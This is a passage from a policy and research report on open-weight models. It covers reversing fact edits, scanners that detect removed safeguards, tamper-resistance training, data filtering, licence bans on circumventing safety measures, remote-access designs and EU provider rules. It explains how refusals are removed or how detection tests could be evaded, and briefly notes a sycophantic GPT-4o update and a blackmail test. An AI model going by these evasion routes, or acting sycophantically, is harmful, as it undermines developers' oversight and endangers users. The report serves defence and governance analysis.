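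Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that reversing a ROME or MEMIT edit can bring back the old answer because the edit suppresses the original fact instead of overwriting it. They trained a single mask, a fixed pattern that switches off some of the edited weights, and it reversed over 70% of edits it had not been trained on.

Removing every edit from a model also removes any useful corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that shrinks individual entries within the largest parts, and trains the amount of shrinkage so that only selected facts revert. On GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the method preserved 74% of the edits that were meant to stay, compared with 21% for deleting the largest parts outright and 85% for a baseline that edited the model again. Jiang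 and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the bad edits, and they expect the method to work only when the number of edits is moderate.

Mao and colleagues are less optimistic. In a preliminary analysis, they found that detection generalised poorly and that reversal was unstable or infeasible.

### Looking for missing safeguards

Safeguard removal changes how a model responds to a whole class of requests, so a checker doesn't need to guess which fact to test. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a scanner that measures how clearly a model's activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It pairs each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, such as a question about building a bomb with one about building a birdhouse. The scanner uses 16 pairs for each of three topics: harmful content, attempts to override instructions, and requests a model should refuse.

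It computes a direction from the two groups of prompts, as for a simple steering vector, and scores every prompt along it. The separation is

d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / s,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of the harmful and harmless prompts, and s is the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 5 and 1 and the spread is 1, the separation is 4. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.0. This separation test needs no reference model.

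Messenger ran it on 14 model configurations with 1 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were ordinary chat models, two had never had safety training, and five were altered. He also gave each model 20 harmful requests. Here are eight of the results for the harmful-content topic:

| Model | Separation | 95% range | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
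| Gemma 2 9B, chat model | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, altered | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat model | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, altered (A) | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, altered (B) | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, altered (C) | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat model | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
| Mistral 7B, chat model | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |

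To test whether the thresholds would work on new models, Messenger set them using 13 models and classified the fourteenth, repeating this until each model had been left out once. Ten of the 14 classifications were correct (71%). With so few models, the true accuracy on similar ones could plausibly be between about 45% and 88%.

Two of the four errors are clear misses. The altered Gemma and version B of Llama both passed, although they complied with nearly every harmful request. The other two errors are more debatable, since the scanner rated Mistral and version A as critical, which was harsher than their labels implied but matched their behaviour.

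The ranges in the table are a bigger problem because many cross a threshold. Messenger recommends judging a model by the lower end of its range. Four of the six ordinary chat models that passed would then fall below 3.5, so the scanner would flag many unaltered models.

A second test compares the model with a clean one from the same family. The model passes if the two directions have a cosine of at least 0.8 and the two separations differ by less than 20%. Version A clearly fails. Messenger also counts the altered Gemma as caught, but at the layer the scanner selects, its cosine is 0.83 and its separation differs by about 15%, both within the limits. The cosine falls to 0.70 in some middle layers, so catching this model depends on checking more than one layer. Version B passes both tests.

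Asking the models harmful questions exposed both misses. It took two to three minutes per model, compared with 10 to 40 seconds for the scan. The difference hardly matters to a company choosing one model, but it could matter to a hosting site with thousands to check. Someone could also evade the questions by training a model to refuse well-known test prompts and answer others. Messenger therefore recommends using both methods.

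Uploaders could also use cryptographic methods, which Casper and colleagues describe, to prove that a model went through a particular training process, but these methods currently require too much computation for large training runs. Watermarks, which let others recognise a model later, can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning or compression.

### Training safeguards to survive changes

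Detection doesn't stop people who remove the safeguards from their own copy. Developers can try to make removal harder by training for it. One approach simulates an attack during training, measures how harmful the attacked copy is, and adjusts the original so that the next attack achieves less. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that make

U(θ) + λS(A(θ))

as small as possible. U is the model's error on ordinary tasks, A(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, S measures how harmful the model then is, and λ sets how much resistance counts against usefulness. Related methods, known as unlearning, try to suppress the dangerous knowledge itself, so that a model without safeguards would have less to offer.

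According to Casper and colleagues, designers of defences meant to make models harder to alter often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers tested these defences, even the best withstood only several hundred training steps. One step can process many examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. At 16 examples per step, 500 steps would use 8,000 examples. Still, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Defences that survived several rounds of fine-tuning tended to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

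The attacks in TamperBench, the public test suite described earlier, broke the safeguards of all five specially defended models it covered. One likely reason is that designers train against a narrow set of simulated attacks, while a real attacker can use others.

A laboratory result on resisting factual edits is more encouraging. When Holmov and colleagues applied their mask during editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This shows that the edits depend on a shared mechanism, but it doesn't yet protect released models, because attackers run the editing software themselves and could leave the mask out.

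### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a developer filters texts about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, out of a model's pretraining data, someone who later removes the model's safeguards will get answers on that subject, but poorly informed ones. To get better answers, they would have to teach the model the subject, which takes more work than making it stop refusing.

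The strongest evidence that models can be made harder to alter comes from experiments by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025. Models trained on filtered data withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning on biological-threat material, and were over ten times as resistant as models with defences added after pretraining. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

The filter also removed many harmless documents. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly removes 2% of the rest. It would discard 950 dangerous documents and almost 20,000 harmless ones, and 50 dangerous ones would remain in the training data.

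However, Wallace and colleagues found that one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that success may depend on the details of the filtering, which are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much they removed. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or tendencies such as toxic language. In cybersecurity, much of the knowledge needed for attacks is also needed for defence, so it is unclear whether a filter could remove only the harmful part.

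O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when the relevant text was in its prompt. This matters more as models become able to search the web. Some unlearning methods at first prevented models from using such text, but tampering removed this protection.

Resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps may also offer little protection. Casper and colleagues estimate that running that many steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle might then be finding suitable training material, and nobody knows how much that would slow an attacker down.

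### What developers disclose

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues looked at the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a language model that year. They read the documents for each one's most popular model or model family:

| Safeguard | Number of the ten that report it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
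| Testing the model after tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing altered copies | 0 |

IBM gave data selection a whole section in its document on Granite 3.3. The documents for gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 each had a paragraph on it, while those for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had one to three sentences. Some of these passages concern later stages of training, so at most six of the documents report filtering the pretraining data. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in the separate paper on gpt-oss mentioned earlier.

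Casper and colleagues stress that a safeguard may exist even if it isn't mentioned. They didn't assess whether the reported measures work. Their survey predates newer families such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

### Should a model resist everyone?

Successful tamper resistance would also obstruct people with good reasons to change a model, such as safety researchers and companies correcting outdated facts. Reversing a malicious edit also changes the weights, so a model that resisted all changes would resist repair too. If someone planted a falsehood before the resistance training, that training might protect the falsehood.

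Developers could instead try to make it harder to alter a model to produce harmful outputs, while leaving it easy to change in other ways. This would also help well-meaning users, since ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards. Filtering the training data interferes less with legitimate editing, because people can still edit the finished model freely. It mainly disadvantages people who need the missing knowledge, such as researchers who work on defences against pathogens.

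In their paper on the risks of editing, Youssef and colleagues propose "conditionally editable" models, which would lose their general abilities after an edit unless the editor used a private key. The developer could keep the key or share it with trusted organisations. The researchers think this would make models much safer but concede that it may be hard to build, and they describe no working version.

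Anyone who has a model's weights can change any number in them, so a key couldn't work by locking the file. Training would have to arrange the weights so that most edits damage the model, and the key would be information about how to avoid that damage. This would require strong tamper resistance, which current methods haven't achieved. An attacker might also repair the damage with further training. If the key leaked, the developer couldn't change the protection in copies that people had already downloaded.

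If a model were trained to break down when edited, outside researchers would need the developer's permission to edit it for an evaluation, and a developer might hesitate to give critics that permission. The training could also cause problems for ordinary users who compress the model. Compression changes nearly all of a model's weights slightly, while a ROME edit changes a single matrix, so the training would have to make the model tolerate compression and still break down after the edit.

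## What can software and model licences do about misuse?

A developer who can't prevent people from altering a model can still forbid it in the licence. Such a ban has some effect on companies, which can be identified, have assets to lose and employ lawyers, but very little on anonymous users of a hosting site. The toolkits' own licences contain no such bans. Some model licences do, though in 2026 Google, NVIDIA and Meta each published models or licence terms without one.

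Anyone who edits or steers a model with a toolkit needs permission from the owners of both, and neither owner can waive the other's terms. The toolkit's licence may therefore allow an operation that the model's licence forbids.

### What the toolkits' licences allow

EasyEdit2 and vLLM-Lens use the MIT licence, while EasySteer and AI Steerability 360 use Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the software for any purpose. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes on the software to include the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed, and it gives users rights to contributors' patents that cover their contributions.

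A ban on misuse would conflict with the standard definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids licences from discriminating against any person or group, or against any "field of endeavor". The field-of-endeavor rule is mainly meant to keep software open to commercial users, but it has no exception for harmful uses. Under the definition, a licence may remind users to obey export laws but may not make those laws part of its own terms. By the same logic, an open-source toolkit could carry a warning about removing safeguards, but it would no longer be open source if its licence banned their removal.

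Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a changed version of the software to offer its source code under the same licence, but they leave users free to run the software for any purpose. Version 3 of the Affero GPL, a related licence, has a clause that lets users remove certain "further restrictions" added to it. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) presents the clause as a defence against software with advertising that users can't remove. If a developer added a term that banned removing safeguards, users might be able to delete that term in the same way.

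A toolkit's licence also normally does not cover the models people edit with it. A model edited with EasyEdit2, for example, contains none of EasyEdit2's code. Developers could restrict how people use the toolkit itself, though it would then no longer be open source. Anyone with an earlier version could still use it under the old terms, and others could reprogram the methods from the published papers.

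### What the model licences forbid

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) allows people to change and redistribute the model but requires them to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids uses ranging from terrorism to spam. For Gemma models before version 4, Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* similarly require users to follow the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. Under NVIDIA's Open Model License of October 2025, users' rights instead end automatically if they disable a safeguard without a suitable replacement. NVIDIA (2026) later published a separate Open Model Agreement without this clause.

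| Terms | Rule on safeguards | Duties when sharing an altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | No action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" | Include the licence and notice, and display "Built with Llama" |
| Gemma before version 4 | No "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters" | Impose the same use limits on recipients, include the terms and mark changed files |
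| Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | None | Include the licence, keep notices and mark changed files |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Rights end if a user weakens a "safety guardrail" without a similar replacement | May set different terms if the sharing itself complies with the licence |
| NVIDIA, April 2026 | None | Keep notices |

The differences in wording matter for editing and steering. The Llama policy's phrase "other safety measures" is broad enough to include a trained tendency to refuse. The Gemma policy (the table quotes the February 2024 version) refers to "safety filters", which sounds more like separate software, although the same sentence also bans intentionally driving the model to break the policy.

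These clauses also matter to safety researchers, many of whom weaken refusals on purpose. The Llama clause has no exception for research. The Gemma clause appears under dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, so a researcher could argue that it doesn't cover a safety test. The question is practical, because EasyEdit2's arson example used Gemma-2-9B-it, which is under the Gemma terms.

The Llama clause covers only intentional removal, while NVIDIA's October 2025 clause doesn't mention intent. As noted earlier, a steering vector for JSON replies also weakened Llama 2's refusals. A company that unintentionally weakened a Llama 4 model's refusals with a similar vector would probably not break the Llama clause. With a model under the NVIDIA licence, it might lose its rights without noticing, if trained refusals count as a guardrail "contained in the Model".

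### Fewer limits on use, more on revenue

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google promotes the change as a way for developers to build without navigating "prescriptive terms of service". NVIDIA's newer agreement, which has the same date, grants rights that NVIDIA can't revoke, though they end for a user who starts certain patent or copyright lawsuits. The agreement doesn't list the models it covers, so its effect depends on which ones NVIDIA releases under it.

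Meta has released models under both a standard open-source licence and a licence of its own. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 in August. In October, Meta released the far larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, under its own Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence's commercial terms as limited and notes that many developers can use the model for free. Meta also gave this model additional safety training because its weights are open.

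The Chinese company Moonshot has added commercial conditions to its model licences, two of which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compares in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Kimi K2 came with the MIT licence plus a rule that very large commercial products must display the model's name. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months. Both rules apply to companies that are large enough for Moonshot to find and bill.

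Someone who removes the safeguards from Gemma 4 and shares the result with the required notices does not breach its licence, but criminal law still applies to what they do with the model.

### Responsible-AI licences

The older Llama and Gemma terms resemble responsible-AI licences (RAIL). These allow people to use, change and share a model but forbid listed uses, and they require anyone who shares the model or a modified version to pass on the same limits. They borrow this requirement from copyleft licences, which use it to preserve freedoms rather than restrictions. Because RAIL licences forbid some uses, they don't meet the standard definition of open source.

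*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of behavioural-use clauses to 2018 and estimates that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences containing them by the end of 2023. Notable examples it lists include Llama 2, the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) puts Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) at 12.1% of models on Hugging Face and open-source licences at 61.5%.

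Limits on use differ between licences. An online generator for RAIL licences offers a choice of 25 clauses, so a company that combines three models may have to follow three different lists of restrictions. McDuff and colleagues argue for standard clauses because too much variety confuses users and weakens the licences' effect, but they would still allow special clauses for fields such as medicine.

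Google's terms require anyone who passes on Gemma 3 to pass on its use limits too. Suppose Ana alters the model and gives it to Ben, who gives it to Carla. Ana must make Google's use limits an enforceable part of her agreement with Ben and tell him about them, and Ben must do the same for Carla. If Ben leaves them out, Carla may never learn of them.

### One altered model, step by step

Suppose a user applies an MIT-licensed toolkit to Llama 4 or Gemma 4, removes the model's safeguards and uploads the result under a new name. The table shows how the licences would apply to each step.

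| Step | Toolkit (MIT) | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the toolkit on the model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Remove the safeguards | Allowed | Breach | Allowed |
| Upload with the original licence and all notices | Not covered | Probably a breach | Allowed |
| Upload without them, labelled "MIT" | Not covered | Further breaches | Breach |

A user who removes Llama 4's safeguards breaks Meta's acceptable use policy, even if they never share the model or ask it a harmful question. Uploading the modified model probably breaks the policy again, because it also bans helping others get around safety measures. Replacing Meta's licence with an MIT label breaches the requirements to include the agreement and the copyright notice. Giving the model a new name such as "FreeChat" would be another breach, because the name of an AI model created with Llama must begin with "Llama".

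The toolkit's developers have no claim, because the user did nothing their licence forbids. Meta could end the user's licence, and the user would then have to delete the model and stop using it. Meta could also sue, and its agreement gives the courts of California exclusive jurisdiction. Someone harmed by the altered model couldn't normally enforce Meta's licence, because they aren't a party to it.

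Whether Meta could act against people who download the altered copy depends largely on whether copyright covers a model's weights. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) calls this unclear. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't cover them, because US copyright requires a human author and weights are likely to count as functional objects.

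Copyright applies even to people who never agreed to a contract. If Meta has a copyright in the weights, the false MIT label gives downloaders no rights, because the uploader had no authority to license them. Meta could then pursue the downloaders and ask the hosting site to remove the copy as an infringement. Without copyright, Meta would have to rely mainly on contract, which binds only those who agree to it, and a downloader could reply that they had agreed only to the MIT terms.

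Meta and Google both write that using the model means accepting their terms, and Google defines Gemma to include copies from any source. A court might still hesitate to enforce those terms against someone who had no reasonable way of seeing them.

Even if copyright covers weights, breaking a licence isn't always copyright infringement. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* cites a 2010 US decision, MDY Industries v. Blizzard, that requires a connection between the broken term and the rights that copyright protects. A ban on using a model for spam has little to do with copying or changing the model. Removing safeguards does change it, and copyright gives owners control over altered versions, so a ban on removing them has a closer connection. NVIDIA's October 2025 licence makes every right it grants conditional on full compliance, which would also favour a copyright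 claim.

A user could publish a steering vector that suppresses refusals, and name the model it fits, without uploading any weights. The Llama policy's ban on helping others would still seem to apply if the user had accepted the policy. A copyright claim would be harder to make, because the vector contains none of Meta's weights.

### How often do the terms survive?

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from popular models to the applications built on them. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for Python programs that mention them, and kept only the programs that actually use them. This left 6,999 models and about 136,000 projects. The table shows how often a project's licence was in the same category as the model's.

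| Model's licence | Same category in the application |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning licence with use limits | 0.4% |

By their rules, 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%) violated the model's licence. In 84.9% of those violations, a permissive licence had replaced a machine-learning one. A later audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), found that machine-learning licences survived in 4.2% of such links. That is about ten times 0.4%, but the terms still almost always disappear from the application's licence.

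These figures probably overstate how often people don't see the model's licence terms. An application's code can be under the MIT licence while the model it uses remains under Meta's. Many programs contain only the model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when first run, so users may still see the original licence there. Jewitt and colleagues count a permissive application licence as a violation because machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. When they used a set of compatibility rules from the European Commission instead, the violation rate fell to 3.2%, and with rules from an earlier study it was 1.1%. They argue that the European rules don't cover the special terms of machine-learning licences. The true rate depends on how many of these applications distribute the model itself, and the audit didn't count those separately.

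Neither audit measured what happens to the licence when people alter a model and upload it again. Measuring this would test safeguard clauses more directly, because these uploads do contain the weights. A researcher could compare each altered model's licence with the original's and count how many uploaders kept the terms, replaced them or left the field empty. Even if every uploader kept the terms, this would show only that they copied the text, since someone can include Meta's full agreement with a model that violates it.

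### Why enforcement is difficult

Twelve of the developers examined in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* release the weights of their flagship model under terms that prohibit certain uses. The paper discusses legal action over those terms as a hypothetical and predicts that many open developers would face substantial barriers to it. Hugging Face also hosts thousands of models openly labelled as altered, which suggests that developers don't pursue every breach, although some of those models come from families without use limits.

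To enforce its licence, a developer would first have to discover the breach, which is hardly possible if the user never shares the altered model. An upload is visible, but the account may not show a real name, and its owner may live in a country where a California judgment is hard to enforce. The developer would also have to show what it lost when someone altered a model it gives away for free. Winning against one uploader wouldn't remove the compressed copies in other people's accounts.

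Some licence powers don't work on downloaded models. Google reserves the right to restrict the use of older Gemma models "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes someone is breaking the terms. It could ask a hosting company to cut off a customer, but it can't remotely control a file on a private computer. Ending a licence has the same limit, because the user has to delete the model.

### Do licences influence anyone?

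*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* argues that a policy can encourage responsible use even if the developer doesn't enforce it. This is most plausible for companies. A bank that wants to steer Llama 4 has contracts, auditors and a reputation to protect, so a lawyer will probably read the licence and may ask whether the steering weakens the model's refusals. NVIDIA's October 2025 clause gives such a company a usable rule, because it lets the company replace a safeguard with a similar one that suits its purpose.

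Companies that run models for others are also easier to reach through a licence than individual users are. Seven providers were already offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when Willison wrote about its release. Any provider large enough to need a separate agreement must negotiate with Moonshot, which could use the agreement to require monitoring or forbid altered versions. If a hosting site's rules allow it, the site can also remove a model over a licence breach without judging how dangerous the model is.

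The audits give reason to be less optimistic, because most of the developers they cover were presumably not criminals. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that many developers choose a permissive licence out of convenience or because they don't understand the model's terms. Their software could propose a compatible licence for 86.4% of the violations between models and applications. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically display the licences of a project's components and warn users when they conflict. This would help companies that had overlooked a use limit, but it wouldn't stop a company from deliberately ignoring one.

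Licence restrictions on use are also less effective when similar models are available without them. Meta could sue the Californian company Abliteration over an altered Llama, but not over the altered GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek models that Abliteration sells. As more capable models are released under permissive licences, a company that wants to remove safeguards can increasingly choose a model whose licence allows it.

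## Who should have access to a model's internals, and who answers for changes?

Developers choose whether outsiders get only a model's replies, some access to its activations, or its weights, and this choice gives them more direct control than a licence does. They can monitor and cut off access to a model on their own servers, but not to a downloaded copy. European Union law also assigns duties to whoever counts as a model's provider. Under the European Commission's interpretation, someone who edits or steers a model will almost never take over those duties from the original developer.

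### Four levels of access

| Access | Research it allows | Misuse it allows | Can the host log it? | Can the host withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Testing prompts and replies | Jailbreaks | Yes | Yes |
| Selected steering controls | Measuring the effects of vectors the provider has chosen | Settings that happen to weaken refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Remote experiments | Reading and changing activations | Suppressing refusals on the host's machines | Yes | Yes |
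| Full download | Any experiment, including lasting edits | Removing safeguards and sharing the result | No | No |

A developer can withdraw a closed model that proves harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version was too sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because people have already downloaded the weights. The developer of a closed model can also check who its customers are and watch for misuse.

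Text-only access limits research, though. An outside researcher can find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, but can't look inside the model to see why the prompt works. They also can't repeat Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6.

A provider could offer a few steering controls, such as a politeness slider. Fine-tuning services for closed models already work similarly, since customers supply examples but never receive the weights. Casper and colleagues note that users can disguise harmful training examples in ways nobody can yet reliably detect. A provider that makes all its steering vectors itself avoids that problem, but it still has to test them, because vectors built for harmless purposes can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

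The amount of testing grows quickly if users can combine vectors. Twenty vectors with five strengths each give 100 settings. The twenty vectors form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of strengths, which adds 4,750 settings. The provider could allow only one vector at a time, but then the controls would be of little use for safety research. A researcher who wanted to check a result against an unrelated vector, like the bookshelf vector described earlier, could do so only if the provider offered one.

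### How a remote experiment works

With remote experiments, researchers can supply their own vectors without ever holding the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a service of this kind, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs experiments written with the NNsight library on shared open-weight models. Suppose a researcher wants to add the politeness vector v at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 405B, with a strength of 2. In the 2024 design, this takes five steps:

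1. The researcher writes the experiment on their own computer and sets one option to run it remotely.
2. NNsight converts the code into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the links between them. This graph takes the activation h from layer 15, computes h + 2v and puts the result back in place of h.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded.
4. NDIF passes the graph to all the processors that hold parts of the model, and they carry out the extra operations while the model runs.
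5. NDIF returns the values that the researcher asked to save, such as the model's predictions.

The graph has to follow the order of the model's own computation, so within a single pass an experiment can use the activation at layer 15 to change layer 20, but not the reverse. Within that limit, researchers can do whatever they could do with hooks on their own machines. NNsight also supports training and changes to the weights.

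On NDIF, many users share one loaded copy of each model, so they don't each have to pay for the hardware or wait for the model to load. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of graphics memory at 16 bits per weight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Better open-weight models were available by then, so the researchers suspect that cost and engineering work were part of the reason. Their survey is now two years old. Tools such as vLLM-Lens have since made large models easier to study for teams that have a cluster, while NDIF is more useful to teams without one.

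### What remote access protects

Remote access adds little protection if people can download the same model. Someone whom NDIF turned away could get Llama 3.1 405B elsewhere and run the experiment without leaving a record. The weights take up about 810 gigabytes, too much for a home computer, but people can rent suitable machines. A shared server might even help someone who wants to misuse a model but lacks the hardware, although the operator could log what they did. For open-weight models, the main benefit of NDIF is that more researchers can study them.

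The same design would offer more protection for a closed model, because outsiders have no other copy to use. The developer could inspect each graph before running it, keep a record and refuse some experiments. In a blackmail test, it could report the blackmail rate and keep the full replies private. Outside researchers could then repeat Anthropic's experiment with control vectors they choose.

Developers have reasons to refuse outsiders access to a model's internals. A competitor might use the activations to help copy the model, and a user could suppress its refusals to get harmful answers. Researchers might also hesitate to rely on access that the developer controls, because the developer could turn away its critics. An independent body could decide who gets access, which would help with this last problem but not with copying or misuse.

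### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can start with text-only access or a small group of testers. If OpenAI had intended to publish the weights of the faulty GPT-4o version, a few weeks of text-only access would have revealed the problem while the company could still correct it. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release, although none of the ten developers in their survey reported using it.

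They also discuss three technical arrangements that fall between a closed model and a full download:

- Split deployment puts some layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. Users could steer their own layers but couldn't run the model without the server. The two machines have to exchange data for every token, so at 50 milliseconds per exchange, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take 50 seconds longer.
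- Hardware locking ties a model to approved machines. These are specialised, and less wealthy developers may not be able to afford them.
- Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute with encrypted numbers. A developer could publish encrypted weights and keep the sole ability to encrypt inputs for them. Current software can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and even a small chat model has billions.

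Split deployment is also vulnerable to attackers who reconstruct the hidden layers. This is easy in small models when only a small part is hidden, but researchers don't yet know how much harder it becomes with larger models or more hidden layers. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking and homomorphic encryption to be useful only in niche applications, so temporarily restricting access is the more practical option for now.

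There is more disagreement about whether a developer should eventually publish the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, and list the decentralisation of power among the benefits of openness. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn, in a statement of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, that the risks spread internationally and irreversibly once a developer releases the weights.

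The same statement estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, keeping one model closed will delay many kinds of misuse by months rather than prevent them. The delay still helps if others use it, for example to fix software flaws before open-weight models can find them.

### Should researchers publish ready-made vectors?

Toolkit developers could also stage their releases by publishing the general library but sharing its most sensitive vectors, such as those that suppress refusals, only with researchers who ask for them. The library would remain fully usable for other work, and the developers would know who had received the vectors.

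Withholding steering vectors would add little protection, because anyone who can apply a vector to a model is already running that model with software that can change its activations. They can usually make a new vector with the same equipment, in minutes if the model is small. Withholding vectors would therefore mainly affect people who can load a finished file but can't prepare the examples needed to make one, and an automated tool already makes it easy for them to remove safeguards.

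Withholding a vector also makes research harder to check, because others can't easily test whether the vector changes what its makers intended or whether an unrelated vector would have the same effect. Researchers could compromise by publishing their measurements and code and providing the vector on request. The case for withholding is stronger if making the vector required expensive training or dangerous examples, since others would find it harder to reproduce. By contrast, a vector for a closed model is of little use to outsiders who can't access its activations.

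### What hosting sites can remove

Hosting sites can delete an altered model under their own rules even if its creator didn't breach the licence. There is little public record of such deletions. The account with 936 compressed copies, mentioned earlier, is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs doesn't report whether the site or the owner removed it. A public log giving the reason for each removal would let researchers distinguish enforcement from voluntary deletion.

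Sites also have to choose between deleting individual models and closing whole accounts. One large redistributor had published 364 of the compressed copies but more than 26,000 models in total, so closing its account would mostly have removed ordinary models. Closing the largest redistributor's account would do less damage to legitimate users, because altered models made up 80% of its output by 10a Labs's count.

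Removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove copies on other sites, and there may be more of these copies than 10a Labs reported, because its study didn't cover the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's site is the model's provider, so the hosting site normally doesn't have a provider's responsibilities. The Act also leaves in place the EU's existing liability rules for online services, which generally protect a host that doesn't know about illegal material and removes it promptly once it finds out. A model without safeguards isn't necessarily illegal, so its removal often depends on the site's own rules.

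### When does a modifier become the provider?

The AI Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Providers must, among other things, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the provider's further duties include testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to restrict access to models since 2 August 2026, and to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

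The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question. In them, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that the modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it compares the computing power used for the modification with the amount used to train the original:

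C(modification) > C(original) / 3.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The one-third threshold appears to still apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* included it in April 2026, and the July 2026 amendments to the Act didn't change the definition of a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says its approach may change as the technology develops. The guidelines aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

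### Why an edit or steering vector falls far below the threshold

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, while running a model takes about two. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations.
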